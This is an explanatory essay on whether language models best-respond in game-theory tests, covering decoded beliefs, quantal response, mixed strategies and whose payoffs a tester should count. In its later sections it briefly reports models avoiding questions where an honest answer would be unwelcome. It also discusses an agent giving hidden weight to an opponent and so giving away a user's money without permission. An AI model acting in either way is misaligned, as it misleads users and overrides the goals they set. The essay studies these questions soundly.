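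Suppose a tester asks a model what it expects, and the model gives a 70% chance that the other player will ask for 20 and a 30% chance of 19. The tester then asks the model to choose. Its expected payoff and loss depend on its request:

| Request | Expected payoff | Loss compared with the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 13 |
| 19 | 19 + 0.7 × 20 = 33 | 0 |
| 18 | 18 + 0.3 × 20 = 24 | 9 |
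| 15 | 15 | 18 |

A model that asks for 15 chooses a number that is played in equilibrium, but by its own estimate it earns 18 less than its best response would. If it asks for 19 with probability 90% and 18 with probability 10%, it earns 0.9 less on average. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) calls this shortfall *best-response regret*.

The measurement is only as reliable as the stated belief. Asking for the belief first may change the choice, while asking afterwards may lead the model to give a belief that fits what it has already done.

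### Beliefs that the researcher supplies

One way to avoid this problem is to tell the model what to believe. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli split strategic thinking into forming a belief about the opponent, evaluating the options given that belief, and choosing. They tested eight models, including o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the guessing game, the 11–20 game and a six-by-six payoff table. The table was new and had no accompanying story, so the models could not have memorised an answer.

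In the first experiment, the researchers told each model how many steps of reasoning its opponent would take. For example, if an opponent who takes no steps asks for 20 shekels, one who takes two steps asks for 18, so the model should ask for 17. Most models still found the best reply when the opponent took many steps, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Many mistakes in the guessing game were arithmetic errors. Scores often improved noticeably when the researchers accepted answers within 10% of the correct number instead of 5%.

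The models then played the guessing game without a supplied belief, against opponents with different descriptions. The typical number of reasoning steps implied by their play was:

| Model | Against a human | Against a language model | Against an expert | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | No limit | No limit |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 2 | 4 | No limit | No limit |
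| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without | 3 | 4 | 4 | No limit |

"No limit" means that the model went straight to the equilibrium, as all eight models did against themselves. They could therefore reason further than they did against humans, and they seem to have stopped early because they expected humans to. In 37% of its runs in a related experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning worked through more steps than its final guess reflected.

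This is good evidence that the models adjust their play to the opponent, but weaker evidence that they best-respond to their own beliefs. If a researcher infers from a guess of 22 that the model expected 33, the guess counts as a best response to that belief whatever the model expected. The models' written reasoning is a partial check, if it reflects how they chose. The first experiment avoids this circularity, but it tests whether a model can find the best reply to a belief that someone else supplied.

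Asking for a prediction before the choice can make a model's play look worse. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, compared Claude models with 298 people in the two-player guessing game, where zero weakly dominates every other guess. About 12% of the students and 38% of the experts chose zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it between 0 and 52 times in 100, depending on the set-up. It did so most often when the prompt asked it to consider what kind of situation it was in and what a person like itself should do. When it was asked the same questions but first had to predict its opponent's guess in a separate step, it chose zero only 8 times in 100.

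The extra step did not necessarily make the model less rational, because a guess above zero can still be a best response to its prediction, as it could be for the students who played this game earlier. Trencsenyi and colleagues were mainly interested in how closely the guesses resembled people's, and their results do not show how often a guess beat the model's own prediction.

### Beliefs that the model forms itself

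Outside such experiments, a model usually has to use an opponent's past moves to work out what to expect. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play rock-paper-scissors against a simple bot. The bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. People finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead of this bot, while the models finished 6.4 wins behind. Such a score cannot show whether the models missed the pattern or spotted it but failed to use it.

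In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these failures by examining the internals of three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-action games, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player has to hide that they don't know the secret word. In the repeated games, the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play, but not that probability.

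The researchers measured the models' beliefs in two ways. They got the stated belief by asking the model. They usually got the decoded belief by training a *linear probe*, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model just before it answers. They chose the weights that best predicted the truth, such as the opponent's actual probabilities, and then tested the probe on new games.

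The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method. The decoded beliefs also had clear weaknesses:

- **Combining steps.** When the models had to tell which of two known strategies an opponent was using, the decoded beliefs of the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. If each strategy also depended on whether the round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%.
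- **Updating.** In early rounds, the beliefs of Llama changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Later they changed too little.
- **Memory.** The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's internal state, and those in the middle were the hardest.

Sobotka and colleagues then compared each model's choices in the two-action games with the best response to its decoded belief. The best response would have earned more in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed 34% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play, and best-responding to its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The models also did worse than the best responses to their stated beliefs.

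The 95% is the share of games with any loss, however small. The researchers scored the probabilities a model gave to its two actions, so a model that gave the better action a probability of 98% would still count as falling short. They report that the models also underused their beliefs when scored only on their most likely action.

Some of these failures were violations of dominance, a simpler test that doesn't depend on beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so one action strictly dominated the other in about half of the games. In their example prompt, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move, while action A earns only 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A fails the dominance test whatever it believes about its opponent. But even if the models fell short in every such game, that would explain only about 50 of the 95 percentage points, so they also fell short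 in most of the games where the better action depended on the opponent.

Llama's preference for the letter A partly explains this. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was A, but a much lower probability when it was B. It still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Including the model's decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise its payoffs.

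More recent models do better. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by best-responding to its stated beliefs in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% of trials with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, showed little bias toward particular answer letters. The three open models had to answer with only a letter, so their results may not generalize well to models that can work out the expected payoffs first.

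### Is a decoded state a belief?

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate that a linear probe can recover from the model's state when it chooses an action. They do not assume that the model uses this estimate. Philosophers often expect a belief to help guide what the believer does. If the estimate does not help guide the model's actions, then by that standard the experiment has found a gap between the model's actions and the information it contains, but not between its actions and its beliefs.

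Two of their results support the stricter view. In the repeated games, shifting the models' internal states towards a different belief about the opponent moved their choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the decoded state had some influence but not much. In other games, the models had to infer which of two payoff tables applied to the opponent. The decoded beliefs about this were the least accurate of all, yet Llama chose the best response to the opponent's actual payoffs 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that it may have based its choices directly on the opponent's past moves, without working out which table applied.

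The probes may also have computed some of the beliefs attributed to the models. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple formula on the game history and payoffs alone. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the models must have computed something about these. But it was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's move probabilities, which are close to a simple count of past moves. The 95% figure uses these probabilities as the model's beliefs, but the model may have stored the moves without ever forming an overall estimate, and the probe may have added them up.

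Sobotka and colleagues reply that the model had the information in an easily usable form, and that using it required only one comparison of expected payoffs. This is a fair criticism of the models, but it is closer to the economists' requirement of rational expectations, that players make good use of their information, than to the best-response standard. Comparing a model's choices with its stated beliefs tests best response more directly, though the stated beliefs may have little to do with how the model chose. The letter bias is the clearest failure, since it is hard to think of a sensible belief about the opponent that would justify choosing an option because it is labelled A.

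### Models that allow for mistakes

A pass-or-fail test treats a player who usually picks the better option like one who picks at random, if both make at least one mistake. *Quantal response* models instead assume that players choose better options more often, but not always. In the standard version, the probability of choosing strategy *s* is

*P*(*s*) = exp(*λU*(*s*)) / Σ exp(*λU*(*s′*)),

where *U*(*s*) is the expected payoff of *s*, and the sum runs over all the player's strategies. If *λ* is 0, the player chooses at random. As *λ* grows, the player comes closer to always best-responding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, defecting is always better by 1, so a player defects 73% of the time if *λ* is 1 and 92% if it is 2.5. The size of *λ* depends on the payoff units. If every payoff doubled and the player behaved as before, the estimate of *λ* would halve.

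In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players make mistakes but correctly anticipate how often others make them. A researcher who fits this model calculates *U* from how the opponents actually play, not from what the player expected. A player who always best-responds to a false belief can therefore get a low *λ*.

*Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated *λ* for seven language models. In a bluffing game, the estimates ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini to 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimate was 1.10 for Kimi K2 and about 0.01 for the other six. Earlier work on other games estimated *λ* for people at between 1.0 and 2.5.

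The Prisoner's Dilemma estimates do not show that six models chose at random, because the method treats each round as a separate game and counts cooperation as a mistake even when a player cooperates to keep a partner cooperating. Overall, the models cooperated in about 70% of rounds. Since *λ* cannot be negative, a model that mostly cooperates gets an estimate near zero. With the payoffs in this experiment, Kimi K2's estimate of 1.10 would mean that it defected in 75% to 90% of rounds, which is hard to reconcile with Pechon-Elkins and Chun's suggestion that its explicit reasoning helped it sustain cooperation.

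They warn that *λ* is also hard to estimate when play is close to equilibrium, because the options then have similar payoffs, so choices between them provide little information. Behavior also depended on the wording of the prompt. Claude Haiku's rate of bluffing fell from 59% to zero when they replaced the story around the bluffing game with a formal description.

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted a more complex version to 22 models in 13 games. This version assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, and that those who take more steps also make fewer mistakes. The main estimate is *τ*, the average number of steps. For o1, *τ* was 4.7 in a game of pure competition but 0.1 in one resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma. For o3-mini, it was 1.3 and 3.4 in the same two games. Jia and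 colleagues conclude that reasoning ability varies with the type of game. But such large differences may also reflect what a model was trying to achieve. For example, if o1 gave weight to the other player's points, its *τ* could be low even if it reasoned many steps ahead, because the method assumes that players care only about their own points.

### When every option is a best response

A player who is indifferent between two actions, as Ann was in HiLo when she gave Left a probability of 1/3, can best-respond with either action or any mixture of the two. So a player with a fixed belief never has to randomise to best-respond, although an equilibrium may require players to randomise with exact probabilities.

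Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models on a lopsided version of matching pennies. One version, with the prizes scaled down, is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row's expected payoff is 1 + 7*q* from Top and 2 − *q* from Bottom. These are equal when *q* is 1/8. Column is indifferent when Row plays Top half the time. In the equilibrium, Row therefore plays Top with probability 1/2 and Column plays Left with probability 1/8. Row has no reason of its own to prefer 1/2 to any other probability, but only 1/2 leaves Column indifferent too.

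When they reasoned before answering, all six models chose Top as Row in at least 95% of their replies, close to the 96% of people who chose it in an earlier experiment. This is far from equilibrium, but Top is the best response for any Row player who thinks the chance of Left is above 1/8. Such a belief would often have been right, since GPT-6 Luna chose Left 23% of the time as Column and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose it 47% of the time. Foster did not ask the models what they expected, so the experiment tests whether they play the equilibrium, not whether they best-respond to their own beliefs.

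Many models calculated the equilibrium and then did not play it. Foster read a sample of replies, including 16 from Gemma 4, and in all 16 the model worked out the correct mixture before arguing for a single action. In one reply, the model wrote that it would flip a coin in equilibrium but had to pick something, and chose Top. This was a best response if the model expected Column to play the equilibrium mixture. In the 11–20 game, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that models kept choosing one or two of the equilibrium numbers instead of spreading their choices. These were also best responses if the models expected their opponent to play the equilibrium, because every request from 15 to 20 then earns 20 on average.

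Indifference can also excuse a bias that would otherwise be a mistake. When Foster lowered the prize from 8 to 2, the game became symmetric, and Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. A player with no reason to expect Left more than Right is indifferent between the two actions in this game, so it may choose whichever is listed first. Indifference doesn't excuse Llama's preference for the letter A, because that preference also appeared when one action was clearly better.

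The models could not have mixed reliably without a random number generator. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning, they almost always chose the letter with the higher stated probability. Access to a random number generator reduced the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less.

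In the game itself, the generator helped only some of the models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it for most decisions, and an opponent who knew their habits could then have gained little or nothing. Against the other four models, such an opponent could still have earned 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4 rarely used the generator when the prize for Top was high.

Being predictable does not hurt a player in a single game if the opponent has no way to learn its habits. But many users may rely on the same model, and Foster points out that an opponent could learn its habits from one copy and exploit them in another. A developer may therefore have good reason to make the model randomise, even if no single choice requires it.

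## What does a failure of these tests show about an AI system?

An AI system that picks a dominated option does worse than it could have under the payoffs the tester assigned. It may have made a mistake, or it may have been pursuing something else. To tell which, the tester has to decide whose payoffs count and who the player is, and either decision can turn a failure into a pass.

### Whose payoffs?

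A language model's payoffs could be the points in the prompt, the goals of the user it acts for, or dispositions that training left behind. Suppose a model gives the other player's points a weight of *w*, so that its payoff is its own points plus *w* times the other's. As the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it then has these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2 + 2*w* | 3*w* |
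| **Row defects** | 3 | 1 + *w* |

Let *w* be the weight the model gives Column's points relative to its own. If Column cooperates, cooperating is better when 2 + 2*w* is more than 3. If Column defects, cooperating is better when 3*w* is more than 1 + *w*. Both conditions hold if *w* is above 1/2, so cooperating then strictly dominates defecting. A tester who counts only the model's own points will fail a model with a weight of 0.6 for cooperating, although defecting would have been the mistake.

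In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) measure how much concern for others players need for their best combined outcome to be an equilibrium. They add a fraction of the players' combined payoff to each player's own payoff and find the smallest fraction that works. This fraction is 1 for this Prisoner's Dilemma, equivalent to a *w* of 1/2, and 1/2 for the Traveler's Dilemma with a bonus of 2, equivalent to a *w* of 1/3. So two models with a *w* of 0.4 could both claim the maximum in the Traveler's Dilemma without error, but should still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

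If a model is told to maximize its own points, those points are the obvious payoffs to use, and a model that then cooperates has either misunderstood the game or not followed the instruction. Without that instruction, the table is only what Bonanno calls a game-frame, which specifies the outcomes but not the players' preferences over them. Weibull (2000) argues in *Testing game theory* that most experiments that seem to refute game theory refute a combination of assumptions. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Many people reject small shares. They can't both care only about money and act on their preferences, but the rejection alone doesn't show which assumption is false.

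The user may also want something other than the most points. Someone who tells an agent to get the lowest price may not want it to bankrupt a supplier they rely on, even if they didn't write this in the prompt.

There is some evidence that training leaves models with stable preferences of their own. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose, so their choices had consequences, unlike most choices over imaginary points. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models were more consistent, with fewer cycles in which they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues think that training objectives do not easily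 explain many of these preferences. Preferences between tasks don't show how much weight a model gives another player's points, but they make it harder to assume that a model has no preferences except those in the prompt.

### A test that nothing can fail

If testers may attribute any preference to a model, they can excuse any choice, as they could under Binmore's view that payoffs merely record what a player would choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a stronger result. They describe an agent as a reward function, which states what it wants, together with a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. At least three accounts therefore fit a model that always cooperates:

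- It gives the other player's points a weight above 1/2 and maximizes its payoff.
- It wants only its own points and always picks the option that is worse for it.
- It wants nothing and simply outputs "cooperate".

Watching the model in more games cannot settle which account is correct, because a tester can extend each one to fit whatever the model does next. Preferring the simplest account doesn't help either. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and one that lists the behaviour and adds that the model has no goals contains hardly more than that. An account in which the model has the opposite of its supposed goals, and always does as badly as possible at achieving them, is also barely longer than the original.

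Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. People rely on such assumptions whenever they agree that someone has acted irrationally.

Treating the stated payoffs as the model's own is also an assumption, and it can lead to the opposite error. Jia and colleagues interpret departures from those payoffs as shallow reasoning or noise. They found that GPT-4o appeared to reason more deeply when they gave it female traits than when they gave it male ones, but the traits may instead have changed GPT-4o's goals.

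### Telling a preference from a mistake

A reasonable assumption for these tests is that preferences concern outcomes, so they should not change when only the names of the options do. An explanation based on preferences then makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. If cooperating costs a model 1 point and gives the other player *b* points, a model with weight *w* should cooperate only if *w* × *b* is more than 1. Three kinds of model would behave as follows:

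| Version of the game | Wants only its own points | Weight of 0.6 on the other's points | Drawn to the word "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual payoffs (*b* = 2) | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Every payoff multiplied by 10 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Cooperating gives the other only 1.5 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Usual payoffs, neutral names | Defects | Cooperates | Could do either |

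Games without conflict, such as the harmony game, provide another check. The older models sometimes picked the worse option in that game, and no plausible weight on the other player's points explains that choice.

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) tested 176 economics students in this way. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner several times, and giving the partner a dollar cost the student between 25 cents and $4. The researchers looked for contradictions, such as choosing division A when B was available and later choosing B when A was still available. Only 18 students contradicted themselves at all, and only three did so seriously. In the main version of the test, 78% of simulated students who chose at random contradicted themselves at least once. People could therefore have failed the test, but most of the students were consistent in how they gave.

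People also respond to the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as the payoff for mutual cooperation increased. Random mistakes by selfish players cannot explain the 60%, because selfish players who chose the better-paying option, defection, more often than not would cooperate less than half the time.

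Language models are less consistent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated the preferences of three open models together with their tendency to make errors, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the previous move. The prompt disclosed the rule the other player would follow, so false beliefs about that player were an unlikely source of error. In simple tasks such as dividing money, all three models weighted their own payoff and the other player's about equally, which corresponds to a *w* of 1. In three social dilemmas, the weight on the other player's payoff was close to zero. Preferences from the simple tasks also failed to predict choices in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. A tester therefore can't excuse a dominated choice in a game by pointing to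 the model's generosity in a questionnaire.

Preferences estimated from one dilemma were more useful for predicting choices in the others. Instructions about what to value also had a large effect, but its size varied between games. Models instructed to care only about the environment had an estimated weight on it of 0.99 out of 1 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but 0.42 in one about using a shared resource. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot uniquely separate preferences from errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

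### Who is the player?

Most experiments treat each running copy of a model as a player with its own points. If two copies play each other, we could instead treat the model as a single player whose payoff is the copies' combined points. When one copy switches from defecting to cooperating, it loses 1 and the other copy gains 2, so the total rises by 1 whatever the other copy does. Cooperating is then the dominant choice. Unlike the evidential argument for cooperating with a copy, this argument works even if the two copies choose independently.

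The player could also be the person who delegated the task. Suppose Alice and Bob negotiate through two copies of the same model, and Alice cares only about her own result. If her copy cooperates to benefit the other copy, she loses 1 point and Bob gains 2. She has reason to complain, because she gets no share of Bob's points even though both negotiators run the same software.

If the other side's choice is independent, the verdicts are:

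| Who the player is | What counts as the payoff | Cooperating is |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Its own points | Dominated |
| All copies, on both sides | Total points | Dominant |
| All copies, against another company's model | Their own side's points | Dominated |
| A user who cares only about their own result | The user's points | Dominated |
| A user who gives the other side a weight above 1/2 | The weighted sum | Dominant |

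When an agent acts on someone's behalf, it usually makes the most sense to treat the user as the player, because the user has to live with the result. But the same record of moves is compatible with every choice of player, so testers need to specify the player before scoring the moves.

### A benchmark that marks defection as failure

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the opposite standard to the Prisoner's Dilemma. It tests 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same decision. The same model usually plays both sides, and it succeeds if its choices maximize the two sides' combined payoff. The models failed in 39% of cases.

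In the 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, a model succeeds only by choosing the option that is dominated for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 98% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. A tester using the dominance standard and the same payoffs would reverse that ranking. Judging by the average scores, these scenarios account for a little over 40% of all failures. Many of the other failures occurred in games such as Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best only if the other side cooperates too. A model that plays safe in such a game may be choosing the best response given reasonable doubts that the other side will cooperate.

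The models cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, but they chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs. The stories may have brought in concerns that the payoffs omit, such as civilian deaths, or they may have made the dominant option harder to see. The models almost always succeeded in the 28 scenarios where the two sides had no conflict, so they could at least follow simple stories. Either way, a model that defects when given only a payoff table may not defect when the same game is presented as a realistic problem.

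### Free-riding by reasoning models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how many tokens to put into its group's pool. The researchers multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

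With all seven players in one group and no rewards or punishments, a player who contributes a token loses 0.77 tokens on net, and the other six gain 1.37 between them. In a single round, contributing therefore makes sense only for a player who values a token for someone else at more than about 0.56 of a token of their own.

The reasoning model o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview did so in 51% of decisions in its only run. Four models without built-in reasoning never contributed so little. Groups of o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens per copy per round, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o. But some versions of the reasoning model o3-mini rarely or never contributed a quarter or less, and one of them earned more than GPT-4o mini. All these models are now old, and Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without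 reasoning.

The prompts deliberately stated no goal, so a low contribution did not show that a model was following its instructions well. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff, a goal it had supplied itself. Llama 3.3 70B, which contributed the most, wrote that contributing would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is wrong in a single round without rewards or punishments, because in a group of seven a contributor gets back less than a quarter of each token. Llama also gave influencing the others and earning rewards as reasons, so its high contributions may have come from error and strategy rather than concern for the group.

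### Is it good for an agent to pass?

A user who delegates a negotiation has good reason to want an agent that reliably pursues the stated goal. An agent that also gives hidden weight to the other side's payoff gives away the user's money without permission. Such generosity is also easy to exploit. When Cobben and colleagues had different models play each other, success rates fell by 6 percentage points on average, and most of the drop was among the most cooperative models.

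Tewolde and colleagues add that training or prompting models to be unselfish works only if developers and users choose to do it. They prefer to change the game. They use known theorems to show that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. This approach requires agents that respond to incentives. Cobben and colleagues also found that adding a mediator raised the agents' success rate by 31 percentage points.

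The opposing argument is that nobody can state every goal in full, and mediators and enforceable contracts are often unavailable, as in an arms race between rival states. In such cases, an agent that pursues a narrow goal well can do more harm than one that sometimes gives up points.

Best-responding can also lead to disaster when both sides do it. In Chicken, where both sides crash if neither swerves, Cobben and colleagues tried to help by adding messages or contracts to the scenarios. When the models read that the other side would swerve, they often went straight, which is the best response to that belief. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

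Scoring models on the sum of the two sides' payoffs only partly addresses this worry, because that sum leaves out everyone else's payoffs. For example, a benchmark that counted only the profits of two colluding sellers would give them higher scores for keeping prices high.

Much of this dispute is about which goals an agent should have, not whether it should pursue them competently. If a user asks an agent to give the other side's losses a weight of 0.6, the agent can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without violating either standard. If the developer builds in that weight without telling the user, the agent makes the same move, but the user no longer controls its goals. A developer could defend doing this when the stakes for other people are high enough, as with autonomous weapons, but it would be hard to defend in an ordinary price negotiation.
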